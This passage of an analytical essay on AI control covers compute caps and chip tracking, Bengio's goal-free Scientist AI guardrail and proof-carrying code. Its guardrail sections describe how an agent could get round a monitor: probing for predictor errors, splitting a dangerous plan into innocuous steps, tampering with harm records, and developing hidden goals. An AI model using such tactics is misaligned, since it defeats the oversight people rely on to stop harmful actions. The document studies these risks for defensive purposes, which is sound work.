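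To show how much power this takes, Yudkowsky uses the example of destroying every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He does not advocate it, and calls it a mild overestimate of what a pivotal act requires. A system that could do it would have to operate worldwide against people trying to stop it, and would be extremely dangerous if its goals were wrong. One without that ability might be perfectly safe, but would do nothing about the laboratory that catches up six months later.

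He adds that the act must be something people cannot already do without AI, since otherwise they would have no reason to wait for AI. His opponents are about as capable as he is and do not want him to stop them. An AI that gets past them has to find solutions its makers could not find, so the makers cannot rely on its weakness to keep them safe.

One critic replied that proving a negative is hard, and that the failure to think of a weak pivotal act is little evidence that none exists. Another hoped that a system superhuman at designing nanotechnology, but no better than a person at anything else, might be enough. Someone who shared this hope thought developers would have to monitor the system's internal state and steer what it learned, because confinement alone would be far from safe enough.

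Yudkowsky doubts that developers can restrict a system in this way, because the methods that work best on the problems we want solved also work on others. For example, nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, but it only makes predictions. Using predictions to change the world against opposition requires many abilities it lacks.

I find it hard to see a way around his argument as it applies to a single laboratory that wants to stop all its rivals. It applies much less to governments, which can already inspect buildings, seize equipment and close companies. They mainly lack agreement to do so, and reaching it doesn't require superhuman engineering.

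 A narrow system that made inspections cheaper or more reliable would help them without having to outwit anyone's superintelligence.

Yudkowsky allows for this possibility, but thinks joint restraint only gains time unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely. Researchers at his institute have since drafted the treaty mentioned earlier. How much time restraint gains depends on what governments can monitor and how long that remains relevant.

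### Watching people for broken rules

In the exchange that followed Shah's summary of Drexler's report, one participant called checking surveillance for broken rules a bounded task. Another asked who would deal with the threats that got past the surveillance. The person who replied conceded that this part of policing was less clearly bounded, but was optimistic because the work could be divided into subtasks that no longer look like an agent's work.

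A limited monitoring AI is less likely to develop aims of its own, but it can still make mistakes. Suppose a million people have the skills to work on advanced AI, and 100 of them each lead a secret, dangerous project. A system that catches 99 per cent of these leaders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 99 offenders and 10,000 innocent people. It would also have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 100 projects, if the misses are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Very few real detectors are this accurate, and writing code for a forbidden project looks much like writing code for a permitted one.

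Governments could respond by collecting more information about everyone, so the proposal leads towards a surveillance state. Turchin mentions that police in New Orleans used Palantir software to pick out potential criminals from their activity on social networks. He also warns that officials could run a worldwide version for their own profit, and that centralised systems often fail to monitor their own operators. He suggests making everybody's activities visible to everybody else, but does not work out how.

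Goertzel accepts that his AI Nanny is "odious" and compares it to government, which he also considers odious and necessary. Narrow tools are easier to abuse in one respect, because they lack the nanny's inhibition against doing what most people oppose. Operators could use a tool that searches for dissident AI researchers to search for any other dissidents.

### Tracking chips

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes monitoring computation, which would give governments much less to watch. Anyone can copy software and send it across a border, but advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. ASML alone builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures most of them, and a handful of firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them.

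A registry can therefore start at the factory. The manufacturer records each chip's identity and first buyer, and later owners report sales, moves and breakdowns. Inspectors can then count the chips at a site and compare the total with the record. A registry is least reliable for chips bought before it existed or falsely reported as broken. The treaty drafted at Yudkowsky's institute would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so it would cover clusters much smaller than the largest data centres.

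Location checks can find some of the missing chips. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A station at a known place sends the chip a new message and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Measurements from several stations can narrow down the location.

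Governments and companies have taken some steps in this direction. The Chip Security Act, a bill that US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips that American companies export. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it can help honest owners keep track of their equipment, but smugglers will leave it out.

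Power use provides a check that does not depend on data from the chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. A site of that size needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A site with 3,600 chips needs about 5 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory, so its power use would not stand out. Power records also cannot show whether a known data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

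For that, inspectors have to verify the workload. Training a large model requires very fast connections among many chips, so one method is to build each chip to communicate only with others on an approved list, which limits the size of the cluster. Another is what Aguirre calls attested training, in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of a recorded training run and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the record is false, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false part. These checks cannot detect a run that the developer never recorded, so they depend on an accurate count of chips.

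All of these checks are narrow tasks with fairly definite answers, and most need little or no AI. An agent cannot change a timing measurement through persuasion, but it might break into the computers that store the results or persuade the people who act on them.

### Aguirre's plan to permit tools and cap computation

Aguirre would limit the training compute of any model to 10²⁷ FLOP and the operating speed of any AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The United States would begin by asking companies to halt training runs that might exceed the training limit. Within about a year, it would require them to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also require chipmakers to add controls to any fast-connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Such a cluster could continue computing only with regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips.

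The United States, China and the other countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would report their use directly to the agency. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced hardware, while those that joined could get technical help. Several parties could share control of the permission system, so a cluster would run only if enough of them signed the permission.

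Below the limits, the rules depend on how strong a system is in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer could train a system that is strong in only one of them, such as AlphaFold, without special permission. A system strong in two would have to be registered. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training, and the developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk before deployment. Developers of such systems would also be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without negligence, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

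Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it so. A company could not, then, avoid the rules by selling a capable general model as a chatbot and leaving customers to connect the tools. This is a sensible response to the strong demand for agents, but it probably puts many of the leading models of 2026 in the strictest permitted tier. Companies would have a large financial incentive to dispute the definitions.

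The limits on computation are easier to define, but Aguirre acknowledges that they are blunt, because computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He expects the limits to prevent a runaway superintelligence, but does not think they would prevent a general AI capable of serious social damage unless they were set quite low.

The operating limit would allow a cluster to run many copies of an agent at once. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters, and so about two trillion operations, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of that rate, could produce 20 million tokens a second. If each copy of an agent produced 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run 400,000 copies at once. That is about 13 times the number of agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

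Aguirre denies that the plan would need privacy-shattering surveillance, because only a few large companies would have to cooperate and the chips could report how much they computed without revealing data or models. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, also dismisses comparisons between enforcing chip export controls and a global surveillance state. The comparison is far-fetched for rules about who may buy a chip, but a remote switch that can turn off a country's data centres is a much greater power. Aguirre admits that at the national level his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation.

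### How many chips a dangerous training run needs

The training compute of a model is approximately

chips × speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves. Take 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and run them at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. The total is

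1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days needs about 96,500 chips, and hiding that many would be extremely difficult. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 965,000 chips for 30 days, or 290,000 for 100 days. A developer who trains for longer needs fewer chips but has to keep them hidden for longer.

However, researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. About 3,600 chips could then perform that computation in 30 days.

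Published estimates of this rate differ widely. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. OpenAI's 2020 estimate, also for image recognition, was slower, a halving every 16 months. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

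| Computation needed for the same performance | Yearly gain | FLOP after three years | Chips needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 16 months | 1.7× | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 20,300 |
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16,200 |
| Falls by a factor of 2.5 a year | 2.5× | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 6,200 |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8× | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4,300 |
| Falls by a factor of 3 a year | 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 |
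| Halves every 5 months | 5.3× | 6.8 × 10²³ | 660 |

After three years, the slowest and fastest rates give results that differ by a factor of about 30. Inspectors would still be looking for a large data centre at the slowest rate, but for a few rooms of equipment at the fastest.

All of these rates come from past progress, much of it made while companies trained ever larger models and published many of their methods. A treaty that stopped large experiments might slow the discovery of better methods. Some methods also help large models more than small ones, so a hidden project might improve more slowly than these average rates. But AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could make future progress faster than any of these estimates.

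Hardware is getting cheaper too. Aguirre reports that the cost of a given amount of performance has fallen by about 30 per cent a year. If that continues while efficiency triples annually, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $13 million in three years. Far more organisations could afford it, and governments would have to watch all of them.

Aguirre's agency could lower its cap to compensate. If efficiency triples each year, the agency would have to cut the cap from 10²⁷ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years and to 4.1 × 10²⁴ after five to hold capability constant. The five-year cap is below the level at which his plan initially requires developers to register.

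The threshold for supervised clusters would have to fall as well. A cluster just under 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 chips, would today need 79 years at 40 per cent utilisation to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, the same cluster could match the capability of a 10²⁷ FLOP run today in about four months. The treaty with the 16-chip threshold leaves a much larger margin, since 16 chips would need about five years to perform even 10²⁴ FLOP, but it requires inspectors to deal with universities and small companies from the beginning.

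### What chip tracking cannot see

A chip registry records only equipment, so it wouldn't show that someone had found a better training method. A small group could find one on a whiteboard or through modest experiments, and it would immediately make every existing chip more useful. Governments could restrict research on such methods, but to enforce the restrictions they would have to monitor what researchers think and write, which would bring back much of the surveillance that chip tracking was meant to avoid.

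The same gap exists inside companies that obey the rules. If thousands of AI agents improve a company's training code, its next model may be much more capable even though its data centres use no more power and perform no more operations than before. This makes self-improvement of the kind Drexler described particularly hard to detect by monitoring hardware.

Aguirre's definition of training compute does cover some indirect routes. If a developer uses a large model to produce the training data for a small one, the computation behind the large model counts towards the small one's total. But a chip training the small model cannot detect where the data came from. Inspectors would need an honest record of the model's history, and a developer with a stolen model has a strong incentive to falsify it.

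Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive or in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A cluster of that size is well below Aguirre's threshold and just below the treaty's. Somebody who copied a legally trained general agent could therefore run it on a small unregistered cluster.

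A self-improving agent could also run in a registered data centre. The operators' records would show a paying customer or an approved internal project, and the chips would be in the right place, doing a permitted amount of work. Somebody would have to examine what the agent was doing to recognise the danger.

Metering would still help with the response. If chips needed a new licence every day, the authorities could stop a dangerous agent within a day by withholding the licences, provided the agent had not broken the licensing system. They would first have to know which chips it was using. If it had spread across rented machines in many data centres, they might have to cut off thousands of innocent customers as well, and decide to do so before the agent moved again.

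## A predictor without goals that vetoes an agent's actions

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner known for his work on neural networks, wants an AI system he calls a Scientist AI to judge each of an agent's actions before the action takes effect. The system would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and it would have no goals of its own.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that people could lose control of an AI system only if it combines intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Removing any one would prevent most of the danger. The Scientist AI keeps its intelligence but can act only by answering questions, and it should come out of training without goals.

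The system is therefore narrow only in its agency. Its knowledge should be very broad, because Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. This rules out using a weak system to guard a strong one. They hope the guardrail would be easier to trust than the agent because it would have no goals that deception could serve.

### How the guardrail decides

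A Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The game of Go illustrates why one might separate them. Its rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. If a world model is similarly compact, developers can use it to generate practice questions, and the inference machine could then keep improving with more computing power even when there is no more real data.

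The system gives each theory a weight according to Bayes' rule:

weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Simpler theories start with more weight. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, so a theory whose description is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less plausible.

To use the predictor as a guardrail, designers first define a harm, such as the permanent loss of a hospital's records. When the agent proposes an action, such as deleting old backups, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause that harm. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. Ordinary code outside the predictor compares the estimate with the threshold, so the goal of preventing harm is written where people can read it.

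In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. They measure the difference in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It would release one that raises the risk from 10 to 15 per cent, a rise of 0.46. The rule is therefore strict about actions that make a rare disaster more likely, and rather lenient when the situation is already dangerous.

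It also assumes that withholding an action is safe. An agent that is halfway through landing an aircraft cannot just stop, so its designers would have to supply a cautious default action.

### Why averaging over theories can be unsafe

If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts harm, relying on the other would be reckless. Averaging their predictions takes both into account, but this may not be enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show why in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is safe, the one who is right may be outvoted.

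The following invented example has three theories, with weights that add up to 1.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0250 |

The average is about 0.026. If the guardrail blocks only actions with an average above 0.03, it allows this one, even though the action has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm if theory C is true. At that threshold, a theory with 2 per cent of the weight could not trigger a block on its own, even if it predicted disaster with certainty.

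Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would block the action. If the weights are right, the average correctly measures the overall risk, so a strict threshold may be all that a guardrail needs. The 2024 paper aims for a stronger result, an upper limit on the probability of harm under whichever theory is true.

The guardrail's cautious rule ranks the theories by weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives.

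In the example, theory A always counts. Theory B has 0.25 of a combined 0.95, or 26 per cent, and theory C has 5 per cent of the total. If α is 0.05, all three count, the highest probability is 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the action. If α is 0.10, theory C no longer counts, the highest remaining probability is 0.002, and the guardrail allows the action.

To get a guarantee, the designers choose δ, the chance they will accept that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

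true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories.

This holds for every action at every time, even if the observations are not independent. However, the true theory must be on the list with a prior weight above zero, and the guardrail must have the exact weights of all the theories.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations. If the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, which is C in the example, then after enough data that theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true probability. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

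### The cost of caution

Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 unrelated situations like the one above, and the weights are right, so that theory C is true in 50 of them. About 26 of the proposed actions would cause harm. Averaging would allow all 1,000 actions. The cautious rule, with α at 0.05, would block them all, including about 974 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless actions is reasonable if the harm is a pandemic, but not if it is a lost file. Anthropic's online monitor checked over a billion decisions in one month, so needlessly blocking 1 per cent of them would have stopped more than ten million.

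A strong guarantee also requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.10, a guarantee that holds with 99 per cent probability needs α below 0.001. A realistic theory of the world takes many more bits to describe. At 100 bits, its prior weight is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the same guarantee needs α below about 8 × 10⁻³³. The guardrail then has to account for almost any theory the data have not ruled out, including fanciful ones in which harmless actions lead to disaster.

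More data eliminates many of these theories, but only if they predict different observations. If two theories disagree only about an action nobody has tried, their relative weights stay the same however much other data arrives. There would be many such cases for a guardrail against unprecedented disasters.

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determined which of them increased the payout, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The agent learned about the pattern from its rewards. A reward above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the game, so seeking large rewards conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 moves, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

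The cautious rule rejected almost every move when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it rejected very little when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The theorem's guarantee applies in this game only when α is below 1/1,024, which is so close to 0 that the agent could do hardly anything.

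The researchers also tested a guardrail that was given the true theory. It nearly eliminated explosions when the threshold was low enough, but explosions were common at a threshold of 0.1. If each of 25 moves carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent. An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a very low threshold even with a perfect predictor.

The experiment is useful mainly because the computer could calculate the weight of every theory. Nobody can do this for theories of the whole world. The paper leaves open how to estimate the weights efficiently, how to find a cautious theory quickly enough to judge an action, and how to keep the guardrail from blocking too many harmless actions.

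### Whether training can produce a predictor without goals

In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the Scientist AI, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. Its researchers think current training methods can produce hidden goals in two ways. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals. Developers then reward them for answers that users approve of, and flattery or deception can win approval. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes changes to both stages of training.

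To keep the Scientist AI from imitating text, its training data would record most statements as claims by a particular source. Only statements such as measurements, proofs and the results of computations would be recorded as plain facts. Suppose a hundred websites claim that a supplement prevents colds. An ordinary language model learns to produce similar text. The Scientist AI would have to explain why the websites made the claim, weighing the possibility that it is true against the possibility that the manufacturer paid them. Users could then ask whether the supplement works, rather than what people write about it.

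To avoid rewarding the predictor for its influence, developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after it gave an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Developers could still record what happened and use it as ordinary data in a later training run.

They illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and publishing a higher probability makes that step more likely. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could publish high probabilities when the number was below 10 and low ones when it was above. But nothing in the setup distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat 10 and −10 as mirror images and cannot steer towards one and away from the other.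 They acknowledge that it could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

In practice, the requirement applies to the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make uneven mistakes. The paper's main theorem therefore concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof assumes that such a limit exists and then takes a few lines. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, so the argument depends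 on their reasons for thinking that both are small.

The paper predicts that *R* will be small because the harms it considers require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error has a 1 per cent chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is a misleading guide to scale, because a single tendency to underrate gradual psychological damage could cause all 10,000 errors.

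The theorem is also about harm that originates in the predictor. A guardrail against a hostile agent can fail even if the guardrail's errors are uncoordinated, because the agent supplies the plan. For example, a predictor that gave a probability of 0.5 for every question would never show that an action increased the risk, so the guardrail would approve every action. Ruling out such failures requires an accurate predictor, and the paper's accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

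Hidden goals could still develop inside the network for reasons unrelated to any reward. The 2025 paper answers that a theory containing a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe and so starts with less weight. It adds that such a theory would predict the data less well because planning takes computation away from the task, which is much the reason Drexler gave. This is somewhat reassuring, but the predictor already has to model people who plan and deceive, so using the same machinery for a goal of its own might take few additional bits.

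In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor would have to explain its predictions in ordinary language and estimate the probability of each step in the explanation. A hidden planner would then have to be visible in the explanations or produce a consistent pattern of errors, which they consider very unlikely. They concede that some of the information in a network might never be expressed in words.

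*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) addresses the older worry that a system that only answers questions could persuade its users to release it. One of its designs limits the system to a short list of answers believed to be safe. A guardrail is close to this design because it only needs to return a number or a refusal. It therefore has little opportunity to persuade anyone, but a guardrail with hidden goals could still approve the wrong action.

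No one has yet trained a Scientist AI that could settle these questions. The 2026 paper gives requirements for labelling the data but not a finished method, and leaves experimental tests to future work. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

### Who defines the harm

Designers have to specify the harm that the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question about values and do not try to answer it. They note that a definition of harm that held up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it is used only in the guardrail and never to reward the predictor.

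That keeps optimisation pressure away from the predictor, but training the agent can reintroduce it. If developers reward the agent for completing tasks, and blocked actions prevent it from doing so, training will favour plans that get past the guardrail. Some of those plans will be safe, but others will exploit gaps in the definition.

The main proposed defence is to consider several interpretations of the definition at once. Suppose the rule prohibits "serious damage to a hospital", and an agent proposes to corrupt the appointment system without touching the building. If "damage" plausibly includes this, the cautious guardrail blocks the action. The method works for ambiguous words, but not for a harm that nobody thought to include.

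An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider one theory about when harm occurs and another about when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well, and both will count as plausible if α is small enough. A guardrail that treats tampering as harm can then block the first attempt, before false records make the wrong theory seem more likely.

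### Judging a stronger planner

An agent may have information that the predictor lacks. Suppose the agent proposes to release a modified virus as a treatment. If the predictor accounts for its uncertainty about the virus, its estimate of the harm should be well above zero, and the guardrail will block the release. But if none of the theories it has found includes the harmful mechanism, the estimate may be low and the guardrail may allow the release.

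Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to finding all the world's mountains with an altimeter while barely able to see. They would give the system every existing scientific theory, so that it would at least consider hazards people already understand. This doesn't help with a hazard that only the agent has discovered. The cautious bound doesn't help either, because it requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. A formal proof that an action obeys a precise rule would remove the need to estimate the action's risk, but few real harms reduce to such a rule.

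A capable agent can search for the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, and the agent can try 10,000 variations. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that has learned where the predictor is weak will need fewer attempts.

The 2025 proposal is to spend more computation on suspicious cases, generating explanations and scenarios that might expose a loophole. When an estimate is uncertain, the guardrail would apply a stricter threshold. Operators could also suspend an agent after a few rejected actions to stop it from trying again. These measures are sensible, but the 2024 paper lists loopholes that an agent has learned to exploit as an open problem, and the 2026 safety case does not cover adversarial questions.

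Alternatively, the agent might divide a dangerous plan into steps that each look acceptable. If each of 1,000 steps multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.01, and the increases compounded, a one-in-a-million risk would rise to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget, with each action using part of it. To enforce the budget, the guardrail would need a way to calculate how the risks of different actions combine, which they leave to future work.

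### Keeping up with an agent that improves

The guardrail has to match the agent, which is expensive. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero began with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

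Bengio gives two reasons why a Scientist AI could keep up with the agent it oversees. Its training has a single correct solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to the right probabilities. In the 2026 paper, he and his co-authors also argue that it could be about as capable as an ordinary language model trained with the same architecture, data and computing power, because labelling claims adds information without removing any. They have not tested this.

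Even if both arguments are right, the agent can improve between two versions of the guardrail. An agent that learns by acting can use each result immediately, while the predictor improves only at its next training run. Operators could hold back every new agent until they had trained a predictor to match it. That would keep the guardrail current but give a lead to competitors who skipped this step.

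It might be better to build the agent out of the predictor. People would write separate, readable code that queries the predictor about the results of different actions and then selects one. The agent would get its knowledge from the same system that guards it, so improving the predictor would improve both the agent and its guard. The agent could still find surprising plans by searching through many of the predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover the safety of such agents.

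### Agents without the guardrail

The guardrail has no effect on an agent whose operators do not install it. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by following its advice at every step, as Armstrong described for tools. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the predictor to block dangerous questions and answers, but anyone who had the model could remove that protection. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot solve these problems, and they call for laws and international treaties.

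Companies still face commercial pressure to turn predictors into agents. In early 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that Bengio was increasingly confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents, which promised quick profits and lower costs. He has since told CBS News that he wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop the development of ever more capable AI.

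A company that adopts the design in good faith will face the same pressure that leads companies to remove human approval, because blocked actions are easier to see than prevented disasters. If it responds by replacing the predictor with a version that blocks less, it is choosing between predictors by the effects of their answers. Consequence-invariance forbids this kind of selection, even if no engineer adds a reward to the training program.

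## Simple checkers that accept only what is proven safe

Bengio's guardrail needs about as much knowledge as the agent it guards. A proof checker needs far less, because it only confirms that each step of an argument follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If an agent must prove that its work obeys a rule before anyone uses that work, a fairly small checker can restrict an agent that nobody understands. This is compatible with a theorem about the limits of computation that people sometimes raise as an objection, because the theorem rules out something more ambitious.

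### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence. The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem correctly in every case.

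To see why no program can always tell whether another program will stop, suppose one could. You could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the first to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. The second program runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". If you give the second program its own text, the first program's prediction will be wrong either way, so the first program can't exist.

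Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. For any computation that has no contact with the outside world, one can write a program that runs the computation and then harms people if it finishes. The program is harmful only if the computation stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore always tell whether a computation stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

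For instance, the computation might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. A perfect harm detector would have to settle the conjecture before deciding whether to let the program run, and likewise for every other problem of this form.

In the paper's terms, a machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program and every input, always finishes, blocks everything harmful and allows everything harmless, but not one that handles only some programs or also blocks harmless ones. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though pessimistic about containment, also notes that the proof applies only when the checker must handle arbitrary programs.

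The paper also assumes that a harm detector would have to simulate the program it judges. But a program with no instruction for opening a network connection cannot open one, however long it runs, and a checker can establish this by reading the code.

To show how hard such questions get, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record holder with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 nobody knew whether another program of that size could beat it, because about 40 seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that none could, and the proof checker Coq confirmed the argument. There is still no method that works for programs of every size, but the collaboration answered the question for every program with five states.

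Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which proves programs correct, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think it is useless against a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would need the state of the world as input to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This argument is about usefulness and is separate from their theorem. It also concerns proofs about the superintelligence itself. Engineers could instead demand a proof about each thing it produces, such as a program or a design, which may be much simpler than the system that made it.

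### Rejecting whatever has no proof

A conservative checker accepts only what someone has proven to meet a stated rule and rejects everything else, including some safe things. Programmers use such checkers every day. In many programming languages, the checker rejects a program that contains an instruction to add a number to a word, even if the program would never reach that instruction. The programmer then has to rewrite a harmless program.

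A perfect checker accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. A conservative checker must also reject every unsafe program, but it may reject some safe ones too. A checker that rejects everything would qualify, so a conservative checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs it accepts.

The halting problem limits which safe programs such a checker can accept. A program that runs a computation and then does harm is safe exactly when the computation never stops. If every safe program of this kind had a proof of safety, we could run the computation while searching through all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually either the computation would stop or we would find a proof. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any fixed set of sound logical rules, some safe programs have no proof, and the checker will always reject them, but it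 still won't accept a harmful one.

The loss is probably small for ordinary engineering. People who write a program usually have some reason to believe that it works, and that reason is often the beginning of a proof, though completing the proof takes most of the effort.

### Making the agent find the proof

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the answer is quick. The stronger system can therefore search for the proof, and the weaker one can check it.

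George Necula and Peter Lee applied this to software in 1996 with a method called proof-carrying code. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that an outside program may read only its own part of the memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it complies. A tool on the owner's computer works out, from the program itself, what would have to be true for the program to obey the policy. A checker then checks that the attached proof establishes this. The owner does not have to trust the supplier or whatever the supplier used to find the proof.

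Suppose the visiting program adds up ten numbers stored in positions 0 to 9. Its counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time, and the loop ends when the counter reaches 10. The proof uses these facts to show that the counter is between 0 and 9 whenever the program reads a number, so the program never reads outside its own memory. If an attacker changes the 10 to 11, the proof no longer fits the program and the checker rejects it. The program still obeys the policy after any change that leaves the proof valid.

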